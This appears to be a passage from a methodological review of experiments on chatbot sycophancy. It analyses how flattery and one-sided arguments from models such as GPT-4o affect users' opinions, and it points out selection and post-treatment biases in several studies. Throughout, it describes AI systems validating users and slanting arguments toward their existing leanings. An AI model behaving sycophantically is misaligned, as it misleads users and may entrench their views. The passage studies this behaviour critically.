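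Recording their views may also have made the control participants' opinions more extreme. Their two ratings correlated at 0.94, so a slope of 1.02 means that the second set was about 9% more spread out than the first (1.02 ÷ 0.94 = 1.09). If stating an opinion aloud makes it more extreme, conversations with an AI would seem to moderate opinions even if they only prevented this effect. Another control group that talked about something else would show whether stating an opinion has this effect. The experiment gives no sign that an ordinary spoken conversation entrenches people more than stating their own view does, but the evidence that it moderates them is weaker than the p-value suggests.

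### Groups formed during or after the chat

Frantzi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify 452 transcripts by whether GPT-4o had been sycophantic. The classification did not predict opinion change after they adjusted for experimental arm and prior rating (coefficient −0.05, standard error 0.25). They conclude that sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but not their opinions, though they caution that the association isn't a causal estimate.

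That coefficient would be close to zero even if sycophancy entrenched people, because rises on one side would cancel falls on the other. The interaction between sycophancy and prior rating is more informative, because entrenchment would make it positive. The estimate was −0.13 with a standard error of 0.09, which counts against a large entrenching effect. But Gemini judged at least 87% of conversations in every arm to be sycophantic, so the comparison relies on only about 40 non-sycophantic conversations.

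Those 40 conversations also weren't a random selection. The AI has more occasions to disagree with a user who argues back than with one who yields early. How open someone was to persuasion may therefore have influenced both the verdict and their post rating.

Cheng and colleagues' finding about objectivity has a similar problem. In one experiment with imagined conflicts, the agreeable reply had a larger effect (an extra 0.72 points) on people who considered the adviser objective. The researchers conclude that perceived objectivity amplifies sycophancy. But participants could judge the adviser only after reading the reply, and people tend to find advice objective when they agree with it.

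Suppose the agreeable reply raises everyone's rating by 1.5 points, whatever they think of the adviser. Half of the participants are self-assured and rate themselves a point above average, and the other half are self-critical and rate themselves a point below. The self-assured call the agreeable reply objective, and the self-critical call the disapproving one objective. Among people who consider their adviser objective, ratings are 3.5 points higher with the agreeable reply than with the disapproving one. Among everyone else, the agreeable reply seems to lower the rating by 0.5 points. Perceived objectivity therefore appears to amplify the effect, although it influenced no one's rating. Asking people before the experiment how objective they consider AI advice would avoid the problem.

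Batista and Griffiths tested whether fitting examples raise confidence among people who fail to find the rule, a group they could identify only after showing the examples. In that group, confidence rose by 10.5 points with fitting examples and fell by 15.8 with contradictory ones. But the type of example may have affected who failed. More people found the rule with contradictory examples, so the comparison may leave out people in that arm who would have failed had they seen fitting ones.

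The selection here is too small to overturn the result. If contradictory examples never stop anyone from finding the rule, then about 6% of the people who would fail with fitting examples are missing from the group that saw contradictory ones. Even if each of them had gained 100 points of confidence, the average change with contradictory examples would still have been −8.6. A safer analysis would include everyone and measure confidence in a wrong rule, scoring it as zero for people who ended up with the right one.

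### Arguments and flattery

Several of these experiments separate what a chatbot argues from how pleasantly it argues, and most of them find that the arguments matter more. Rathje and colleagues report that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm, human-like style did not significantly affect how much people thought they were in the right.

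Across their tasks and chatbots, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the gap between the camps ended up about 0.11 standard deviations wider for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning. This share predicted the effect better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Users influence what a chatbot says to them, so the relationship might have reflected the users more than the chatbot. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the chatbots' first responses to standard opening messages, which no participant could have affected, and still found an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations per 10 points (p = 0.004).

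*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes a more direct test. Participants looked up ranked-choice voting with an AI that gave information for or against it, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone, with both slant and tone randomly assigned. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller but significant effect. This conflicts with Frantzi and colleagues' finding of no association, and the random assignment of tone makes it the stronger evidence on whether tone can change attitudes at all. It is less informative about entrenchment, because ranked-choice voting is relatively unfamiliar and many participants may have had no leaning for a sycophantic chatbot to reinforce.
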